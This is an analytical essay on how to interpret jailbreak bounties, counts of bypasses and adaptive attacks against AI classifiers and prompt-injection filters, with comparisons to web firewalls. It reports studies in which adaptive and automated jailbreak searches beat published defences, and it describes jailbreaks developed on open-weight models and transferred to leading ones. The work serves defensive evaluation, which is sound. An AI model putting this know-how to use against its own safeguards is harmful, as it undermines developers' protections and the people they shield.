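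Independent testers can also keep their own records. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The 88% fall from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is more credible because 0DIN benefits commercially from a high count. But 0DIN had only days to test Fable 5 before Anthropic withdrew the model, and 0DIN calls 11 a minimum. The count also excludes any new jailbreaks that someone might find by studying Fable 5 itself.

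## What can be inferred from prices, counts and unclaimed rewards?

Like 0DIN's count for Fable 5, every bounty's count is a minimum, because it leaves out bypasses that nobody has found. Organisers want to know how hard the next bypass would be to find, but they have to infer this from the reports they receive and the rewards they pay. Statisticians, biologists and economists have methods for estimating such quantities, though bounties usually violate the assumptions behind them.

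### No success among 183 people

Suppose each participant in a bounty independently has the same chance p of finding a qualifying bypass. If all n participants fail, the calculation used earlier for Imperva's zero false positives gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Anthropic's 2024 bounty had 183 active participants and no universal jailbreak, which puts the upper bound on each participant's chance of success at about 1.6%. At that rate, the 339 participants in the public challenge would produce five or six successes on average. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If each person's chance was 4 in 339, a group of 183 would have no successes about one time in nine. So the two results would be compatible even if both groups had attacked the same system.

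The rule also works with hours. The 183 participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, so the bound is about one success per 1,570 hours. This calculation treats a beginner's hour as equal to an expert's.

The uncertainty is larger than these bounds suggest because participants aren't independent. They read the same published jailbreaks and may use the same AI tools. If 183 people tried only 20 different approaches between them, n is closer to 20 and the bound rises to about 14%. Varied attempts can also find more than similar ones. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested ten AI models on finding known flaws in real software, dividing a fixed number of searches among several models found more flaws than giving them all to one, because the models missed partly different flaws.

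Participants also differ in skill. If organisers chose them at random, the bound would still apply to the average chance of success in the population. But an average of 1.6% could mean that everyone has a small chance, or that about one person in 60 is almost certain to succeed. Organisers also don't choose at random, and the Core Rule Set's two bounties showed how much the choice of participants matters.

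Bounty hunters are not a sample of real attackers either. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined more than 31,000 valid security reports for the browsers Chromium and Firefox and identified 55 flaws that attackers had exploited. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected versions in general use, compared with 79% of outside hunters' reports. In Firefox, the component that attackers exploited most often was rare in hunters' reports. Fifty-five flaws are too few for firm conclusions, but they give no reason to assume that hunters and attackers look for flaws in the same places.

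The security researcher Dan Geer points out another difficulty with zeros. If a security system never fails, he writes, there is "no way to disambiguate good luck from spending too much" (quoted in Financial Cryptography's *The difference between 0 breaches and 0+delta breaches*, 2010). A bounty with no finds is similarly ambiguous, because the filter may be strong or the search may have been weak.

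One way to tell the difference, mentioned in *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), is to plant flaws and see how many the testers find. An organiser could open ten gaps of varying difficulty in a test copy of a filter. If testers found nine of them and nothing else, few other bypasses of similar difficulty would probably remain. If they found only one, the search would have been too weak to show much.

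### Estimating the bypasses nobody found

When hunters do find bypasses, the overlap between their lists helps estimate how many remain. Biologists estimate how many frogs are in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have marks. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested using this method, called capture-recapture, on software flaws.

Suppose two groups attack the same filter separately. One finds 12 bypasses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first group found six of the second group's ten, or 60%. If its 12 finds are also 60% of all the bypasses that exist, the total is 20:

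total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the groups know of 16 bypasses, so about four remain undiscovered. For small numbers, Geer recommends a slightly different formula, (13 × 11 ÷ 7) − 1, which gives about 19 bypasses in total.

This estimate assumes that all bypasses are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the filter has 66 bypasses, of which six are easy and 60 are hard. Both groups find all the easy ones. The first group also finds six hard ones, and the second finds four. With 60 to choose from, they will probably have no hard ones in common. If so, their lists again contain 12 and 10 bypasses with six in common, and the estimate is still 20, less than a third of the true number. The easy bypasses create an overlap that makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

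Real flaws vary in this way. In *HoF-Bench*, every model found 21 of the flaws and no model found 11 others. Most of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP code, while nine of the 11 were in C. Comparing the models' lists would not have shown that those 11 existed. In the browser data, hunters tended to rediscover a flaw either within days of the first report or much later. Atefi and colleagues conclude that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and that others may stay hidden for a long time.

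Geer describes a partial remedy from a 1993 study of design reviews, which is to group flaws by difficulty and estimate the number in each group separately. In the example, this gives six easy bypasses. For the hard ones, the simple formula fails because it would divide by zero, and the corrected formula gives (7 × 5 ÷ 1) − 1, or 34. That is still too low, but the organisers can at least infer from the lack of overlap that many hard bypasses probably remain.

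None of this is possible unless organisers record duplicates. Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, but later reports of the same flaw help show how many remain. A programme with 50 bypasses and 40 duplicates has probably found most of the easy ones, while one with 50 bypasses and two duplicates may have many left. Duplicates are common enough to be useful. Ozment (2005) used data on rediscovered flaws to refute the claim that hunters are unlikely to find the same one, and in the browser data hunters found about 9% of the flaws in public releases more than once.

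Organisers should also publish how quickly they fixed each bypass, because a quick fix leaves less time for a second report. Chromium's developers took 12 days on average to fix flaws in test versions and 81 days to fix those in public releases. Hunters rediscovered about 4% of the flaws in test versions, half the rate for public releases, although fewer hunters look at test versions.

Capture-recapture also requires the filter to stay the same, but Vercel, for one, kept updating its firewall during its bounty. Geer describes another method for animals that the biologist removes from the pond, which corresponds to fixing each bypass as it comes in. It compares two hunts of equal length:

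total = (first catch)² ÷ (first catch − second catch)

If hunters report 20 bypasses in the first week and 15 in the second, the estimated total is 20² ÷ (20 − 15), or 80, of which 45 remain to be found. But the second count may also be lower because some hunters have lost interest.

There may be no fixed total to estimate. Ozment's models suggested that hunters were gradually using up the flaws in an old version of the operating system OpenBSD. But Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, finds no reason to think that the supply of flaws is limited in practice. The number of inputs that get through a filter is practically endless, because an attacker can always add a harmless word. Only kinds of bypass can be counted, such as the 24 classes in the WAFFLED study, and the estimate then depends on how the organisers define a kind.

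### What an unclaimed reward proves

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, measures a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it. A developer can put a lower bound on this cost by offering a reward for every new flaw and fixing each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit from reporting it, so if nobody does, the next flaw must cost at least as much as the reward to find.

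When someone buys a flaw in a product, the price is an upper bound on the cost of breaking that product. If the flaw sold for $100, a criminal could presumably have bought it for $100 too.

*A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Böhme, 2006) compares rewards like these with other markets, including contracts that pay out if a particular security event occurs. The price of such a contract could change with each new piece of information, whereas an unclaimed reward stays the same whether hunters have nearly succeeded or never tried.

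Schechter's lower bound holds only if people know about the offer, can take part, expect to be paid and have no better buyer.

Hunters need time to hear about a reward and act on it. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that valuable flaws can take months to find, so a reward that goes unclaimed for a week is weak evidence that a filter resists bypass. Anthropic announced the prizes for its week-long challenge only on the third day, which left hunters even less time to respond to them.

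Many programmes also restrict who can take part. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that public programmes on HackerOne attract on average 3.5 times as many hackers as invitation-only ones. Many programmes have since tightened their rules because they received so many poor AI-generated reports, and *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists several examples. The platform Immunefi allows newcomers one report a day until they earn their first reward, and the platform Cantina requires a deposit with each report. The Node.js project blocks newcomers without a track record, and the curl project ended its bounty in January 2026.

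Oyama and colleagues model what happens when taking part becomes more costly for skilled hunters but not for attackers, who never use the platform. In their main example, the number of skilled hunters falls from about 26 to 9. Each remaining hunter searches harder, but total searching still falls. These figures are modelled, not observed, but they show how the number of reports could fall while the software stays just as weak.

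Uncertainty about payment lowers the minimum cost of finding a bypass that can be inferred from an unclaimed reward. If the reward is $25,000 but a hunter expects a valid bypass to earn it only half the time, because someone else may report it first or the organisers may reject it, a bypass is worth $12,500 to that hunter. The unclaimed reward then shows at most that finding one costs more than $12,500. The security company GitGuardian, for example, reported leaked private keys and received nothing, because the reviewers demanded proof that would have required an actual attack.

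Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004) describes one safeguard from Schechter's later work, a trusted third party that checks reports and makes sure the developer pays. Ozment also concedes that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because hunters consider risk and transaction costs. A person may reasonably refuse to spend 200 hours on a one-in-ten chance of $25,000, even if the gamble would pay off on average.

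Some hunters can gain more by not claiming a bounty. Wang and colleagues report that brokers who trade in attack methods tend to offer far more than bounties do, though only for a narrow range of flaws. The Core Rule Set's maintainers learned that a firewall bypass can also be worth more to a finder who keeps it secret. In Sridhar and Ng's data, financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than other companies, compared with a median of four per programme, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Flaws in banks may be easier to sell to criminals, but banks may also have better security.

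Anthropic's unclaimed top reward in 2024 is some evidence of what the invited hunters could find in two months for $15,000, but it doesn't show what a universal jailbreak would cost anyone else.

### What a paid reward proves

The upper bound is more reliable because a sale at least proves that the flaw exists. But many bounty hunters also work for reputation, experience or the public good and may accept less than their time is worth, so an attacker who had to hire them might pay more.

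When every bypass earns the same reward, the number found shows how many hunters will supply at that price, not how much each one costs to find. The pair who spent about 12 hours on one of Vercel's $50,000 bypasses might well have done the same work for much less. Nor is $50,000 a lower bound on the cost of finding another bypass, because new ones were still arriving near the end of the bounty program.

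Schechter's solution is to start with a low reward and raise it until someone claims it. Suppose finding a bypass would cost one hunter $2,000 and the next-lowest-cost hunter $5,000. The first can wait for the reward to grow, but not far beyond $5,000, because the second would then claim it. The reward paid therefore approximates the second-lowest cost. If the developer fixes each bypass and starts again, rising payments would suggest that the filter is getting harder to beat. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak, which resembles one step of this process, but only if nobody had claimed the lower reward.

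Even an accurate estimate of what a bypass costs is useful only when compared with what the bypass is worth to an attacker. In Schechter's example, a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, provided the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attacker with a firewall bypass often can spread the cost, because the same bypass may work on thousands of websites.

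### How hunters respond to more money and more competition

Several studies have measured how the number of finds changes with participants and rewards. They cover ordinary software flaws rather than filter bypasses.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Finds grew slightly faster than the number of hunters, in proportion to hunters¹·¹⁰, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.14 times as many finds.

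This supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that each new person brings skills the others lack. Products with more flaws may simply attract more hunters. The data came from lists of rewards, so they presumably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If so, every hunter in the data has at least one find, and the number of finds will rise with the number of hunters almost automatically. Maillart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no information on how long anyone searched.

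A hunter soon runs out of finds in any one programme. The chance of reaching a higher number of finds falls faster than the total reward rises, so hunters do better by moving between programmes. A programme's rate of finds falls roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ time⁰·⁴, so at ten times the age the rate is about 40% as high. Sridhar and Ng also found that older programmes receive fewer valid reports. A falling count can therefore mean that flaws are getting scarce or that hunters have gone elsewhere, and the removal method can't distinguish between the two.

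The studies disagree about how much competition from new programmes matters. Maillart and colleagues estimate that each new programme reduces the number of reports an existing one receives by between one and two a month. Sridhar and Ng, with more than 3,800 monthly observations, found no statistically significant effect. They object that companies in the earlier study may have joined because existing programmes were doing well. But that would tend to hide a negative effect rather than create one, so it doesn't explain the earlier result.

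The best evidence on rewards comes from Google, which raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They calculated the elasticity, the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in the average payment.

| Type of flaw | Finds per month, before | Finds per month, after | Elasticity |
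|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.2 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| In the most sensitive products | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.2 |

The overall figure is close to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Sridhar and Ng found on HackerOne. They concluded that money isn't hackers' main motive, but they couldn't account for the severity of flaws and suspected that their estimate was too low. Google's data suggest that hunters respond much more strongly to higher rewards for the most valuable flaws, but the estimate of 7.2 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 32) because it rests on about 26 flaws.

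Before July 2024, Google received about one report every three months of a flaw in its most sensitive products. After it raised its rewards that month, it received more than three a month. Wang and colleagues know of no significant change to the products that would explain the rise, though they can't rule one out. Google programmes with unchanged rewards had no similar rise. The earlier scarcity of reports was probably due at least partly to the lower rewards, so an outsider could have been wrong to infer from it that few flaws remained. The same could be true of universal jailbreaks, which are also rare and laborious to find, but nobody has measured how the number found changes with the reward.

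After Google raised its rewards, the number of new hunters per month hardly changed, but it attracted a few very productive newcomers, and its existing hunters turned to more valuable flaws. A count of participants can therefore miss a large change in how well people are searching.

All these figures predate the widespread use of AI for finding flaws. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli and Errico (2026) argue that checking reports and fixing flaws is becoming the bottleneck, because AI is producing both good and bad reports faster than maintainers can handle them. If so, a count of confirmed flaws may partly reflect how many reports the staff had time to check.

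### What a programme would have to publish

Outsiders could draw most of these inferences if a programme published the following:

- **Effort:** how many people tried, including those who found nothing, and how their hours and queries were spread among them. A total of 4,000 hours from four experts means something different from one hour each from 4,000 visitors.
- **The offer:** the reward, the dates, who could join, and any changes to these or to the filter along the way.
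- **Finds:** the date of each bypass, the hours it took, the date of the fix and every duplicate, grouped by the weakness that caused it.
- **Rejections:** how many reports the organisers rejected and why, and how many they hadn't yet read.
- **Time unclaimed:** how long the reward had been on offer since the last fix without a valid report.

Anthropic already publishes participant numbers and hours. The most useful addition would be the number of duplicate reports, because without it nobody can estimate how many bypasses the bounty hunters missed.

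## What do these tests show about an attacker who adapts?

Even complete records of a bounty show only what the participants did under the organiser's rules. A real attacker has different knowledge, time and money. Attackers also watch how the filter responds and try again, as good bounty hunters do, but a static test doesn't measure this.

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a fixed list of attacks, and an attacker picks new attacks of the same kinds at random. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which passes 50% at 69 tries and 95% at 299. Real attackers don't pick at random. An attacker who learns from each response may need far fewer tries, while one who keeps rewording a bad idea may fail thousands of times. The filter's owner can't tell from the 99% score which to expect.

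### Twelve published defences, attacked again

Researchers learned this years ago when they tried to protect image classifiers against manipulated pictures. Defences presented at leading conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Research on language models then largely went back to testing defences against fixed lists of attacks and generic attacks not adapted to the defence.

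Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences with automated methods that adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the 12, on at least one AI model. They succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a rate of 2%.

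Four of the 12 are filters, separate models that look for hidden instructions in what an AI agent reads. The researchers tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The results below are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
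|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard had a perfect score against the fixed attack and also did best against the adaptive search, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an unguarded one. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their modest resistance if they were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

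A fixed attack can also be too weak to measure anything. The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a filter, so a static test would have given the unfiltered model a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded against the unfiltered model 75% of the time.

Three of these filters are small classifiers, and the attacking program had access to each filter's confidence score. The 90% figures therefore don't apply to Anthropic's classifiers, which are much larger and give an attacker less information. But in 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack succeeded against classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed.

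Later studies found the same gap between static and adaptive results, though some comparisons exaggerate it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences, including PIGuard, that had low attack success rates in static tests. The static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from 40 that the researchers describe as a "vulnerable subset", so some of the gap may reflect the choice of cases.

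*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports automated attacks on three of Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to copyright. Against Opus 4.8, fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts and the best adaptive search in 8.5%. These rates, which differ fiftyfold, aren't directly comparable because each request got six fixed disguises but only one adaptive search, which itself consists of many prompts. If the 80 successes with fixed disguises all came from different requests, those disguises worked on 1% of requests, and the adaptive search was still about eight times as successful.

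Many developers still rely on static tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a newer group of defences, which restrict what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. Most published security results for these defences also come from fixed benchmarks.

### People against a search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge, although nobody told them which systems had a defence.

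The participants and the automated search attacked the same system in 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Much of that difference comes from the number of participants. Only three of them tried all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated search. The search also ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have done much better.

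In the contest, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard on than with it off for five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% without the filter to 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks things can't help an attacker, so the cause must be something else, such as who attempted each version or how much practice they had. Success rates per submission in a contest are therefore a poor measure of what a filter contributes.

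### How testers differ from attackers

Testers have some advantages over real attackers and lack others. Their advantages can make a test understate how well a filter would resist real attackers.

| | Testers | Real attackers | Tests tend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | often a description, sometimes the filter's internal scores | usually only whether an attempt got through | understate robustness |
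| Number of tries | limited by a budget or closing date | no fixed limit | overstate it |
| Time | days to months | as long as the system is in use | overstate it |
| Money | mostly prizes | from almost nothing to a government's budget | do either |
| Risk of a ban | usually none | high for AI accounts, low for websites | understate it |
| Keeping a bypass secret | must report it to be paid | can keep and reuse it | overstate it |

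The retest of MELON, one of the 12 defences, suggests how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. The automated search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of MELON, and still succeeded 76% of the time with no information about it. After Vercel's bounty, Hacktron found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could repeat all of the team's bypasses when given a reconstructed copy of the firewall, but did poorly without one. When a filter's rules are public, as with the Core Rule Set, testers have no advantage because attackers can read the rules too.

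The search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* could make 800 tries per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, so more tries with the same method would probably have added little. A longer test mainly gives people time to think of different methods. In Anthropic's public challenge, for example, nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth day. Few real attackers have the advantages of a contest, though, where hundreds of people attack at once, often against a filter that the organisers have agreed not to change.

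A $25,000 prize is far more than a curious teenager would spend on a jailbreak and far less than an intelligence service could spend. Whether a test with that prize overstates robustness depends on which attacker the developer is worried about.

UK AISI ran its automated attack on accounts that were exempt from bans. AISI notes that the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. This makes the result a weaker forecast of what attackers could do on ordinary accounts, because a method that needs a great many blocked attempts is much harder to use if each one might end the account.

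Attackers can avoid some of that risk by practising elsewhere. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast page from September 2026, mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that then worked on leading ones. Nobody can ban a user from a model that runs on their own computer. Attackers can practise on firewalls in a similar way. Hacktron put a simple site of its own on Vercel to study how requests arrived. An attacker who loses access to one website can also usually come back from another address.

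**Secrecy** is probably the difference that matters most for a filter's long-term safety. A bounty hunter who reports a bypass is paid once, and the developer then fixes it. An attacker can keep using a bypass until someone notices, or save several and use them together. Tests can't count the bypasses that people keep secret. Monitoring reduces the attacker's advantage, since using a bypass leaves traces. For Fable 5, Anthropic began to require customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so it could investigate jailbreaks.

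Some of these differences raise the measured success rate and others lower it, so the rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what real attackers would achieve. A single bypass is firmer evidence, because a real attacker could find it too, provided the testers used no more knowledge, tries or time than the attacker would have and did not rely on an exemption from bans.

### Human hours when the attacker is a program

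Many of the best-known results for AI classifiers are reported in hours of human work. That made sense when people had to find jailbreaks by hand. Hours were a rough measure of the effort an attack took, and adding attackers meant finding more people with the right skills.

A program breaks this link. In Franco's study, uncensored open-weight models running on local computers wrote the attacks without a human expert. They got 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 and more than 1,200 from each of the other two models, usually within the first one or two revisions of a prompt. The study attacked whole models on a wide range of subjects, so it probably measured the models' own refusals more than Anthropic's classifiers, which concentrate on weapons and hacking. It is still good evidence that attempts now take little human effort.

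The number of hours an attack takes also becomes harder to interpret. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In another test, the team used a program that sent thousands of prompts. If the team also used a program in the six-hour test, that time isn't comparable with six hours of a bounty hunter typing prompts by hand.

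Most of the human work now goes into building the attack program. UK AISI's attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Once built, it was cheap to run. Suppose a team spends 1,000 hours on a program that then needs almost no further work. If the program defeats 50 filters instead of one, the time spent per filter falls from 1,000 hours to 20, a 98% drop, even though the first filter hasn't changed.

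The difficulty of building such programs protects developers from less skilled attackers, and AISI withheld some details to keep them hard to build. That protection will last only until someone publishes an equivalent tool or a general-purpose AI model can write one. The attacking models in both *The Attacker Moves Second* and Franco's study were well behind the best models of late 2026, so an attacker who starts today would probably succeed more often than those studies report.

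Results from automated attackers go out of date too. On the two kinds of attack that Franco ran against all three models, the success rate was 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for the newer Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 may be less robust, but part of the increase could come from a better attacker, since Franco switched to a newer attacking model between the two tests.

Attack programs also produce false successes, because they search for whatever scores highly. In one part of Franco's study, a panel of five AI judges confirmed only 15.5% of the answers that the attack software had counted as harmful. Nasr and colleagues had the same problem and checked all their successful attacks by hand. An automated success rate without such a check could be several times too high.

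### How far the comparison with firewalls goes

Firewalls have a longer history of adaptive attacks than AI classifiers, and that history can help predict how attackers will adapt to classifiers. The comparison works well in three respects.

No list can cover every input that a firewall or an AI classifier might receive. Both also have to judge input that a different program will interpret. Hacktron attributes firewall bypasses mainly to differences in how the firewall and the application interpret the same input, which the WAFFLED study looked for. An AI classifier is often smaller than the model it guards, and the larger model may understand a disguised request that the classifier doesn't. Defenders fix both kinds of filter after each bypass they learn of, and attackers then study the fixed version. About half a day after its first three bypasses, Hacktron found that Vercel had changed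 the firewall, and the team soon got past the new rules as well.

The comparison is weaker for permanent repairs. Once a site's owner installs the corrected version of Next.js, React2Shell no longer works there, however someone disguises it. Vercel also seems to have removed the mismatch that Hacktron relied on by having the firewall search the raw request, though this slows it somewhat and may cause more false alarms. An AI model can't be corrected in the same way, because much of its dangerous knowledge is also useful. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. After the Amazon report in June, it could only retrain a classifier, which led to more false alarms. Its draft severity scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if no repair is likely soon.

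This difference is smaller for firewalls with general rules, since the Core Rule Set's maintainers can't correct the websites they protect either.

Grading also differs. In Vercel's bounty, a hunter either captured the secret value or didn't. With AI models, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and even good judges disagree. Franco's five judges, all leading AI models, assessed the same 6,840 answers. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of them as harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. A developer who chose Gemini instead of GPT as the judge could report less than a third as many jailbreaks without changing the model being tested. Franco counted an answer only if four of the five judges agreed, which is a sensible rule, but what counts as harmful is still disputed.

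A single successful bypass can do more harm with AI than on a website because the worst possible outcome is worse. A website's owner can usually survive a few successful attacks, and many have a second layer of protection like Vercel's. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, one success could do unacceptable harm, and monitoring may identify the user only after the model has answered. Outside the worst cases, though, the contrast is easy to overstate. People argue that nobody can take back an answer that helps someone make a weapon, but a stolen customer database can't be taken back either, and one bypass for React2Shell could have worked on thousands of sites. A would-be weapon maker also usually needs many correct answers, as well as materials and skill.

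### Expensive to beat, or simply beaten?

One way to read this evidence is that a filter succeeds if it makes attacks take enough effort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* takes this view. The company suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make universal jailbreaks take a great deal of effort, keep the rest narrow, and use monitoring to catch what gets through. It argues that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, developers could hardly release any.

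AISI's tests support the idea that safeguards can greatly increase the effort an attacker needs. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that the institute's red team needed five hours to unlock biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any more resistant than weaker ones, so Davies credits the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. Every system still failed eventually. Despite their criticism, Nasr and colleagues describe filters as useful but limited and agree that they can stop unsophisticated attackers.

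On the other reading, a filter has failed if anyone can find a reusable bypass. Nasr and colleagues use a similar standard. They wouldn't call a defence robust if any adaptive attack beats it, and they don't regard a few days of computing time as real protection. But they say they didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so their success rates can't refute the weaker claim that a filter makes attacks harder. Their table slightly supports that claim, since the median number of tries rose from 13 without a filter to 46 with PIGuard, although 46 is still very few for a program.

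Judging a defense by how much effort it takes to bypass makes more sense when attackers are numerous and mostly unskilled, the defender can tolerate any single success, and the defender finds and fixes bypasses quickly. That describes most attacks on websites and much everyday misuse of AI. It makes less sense when one skilled person can do the hard work of finding a bypass and share it with everyone else. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find and then circulates for a month, the second user needs almost no effort, so the difficulty of finding it protected the system only until the first success.

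The choice between the two views therefore depends heavily on how long a bypass remains usable, which tests rarely measure. They record how long people took to find a bypass and sometimes how long the developer took to fix it after receiving a report. If someone keeps a bypass secret, the developer receives no report, so the time to fix it can't be measured this way.
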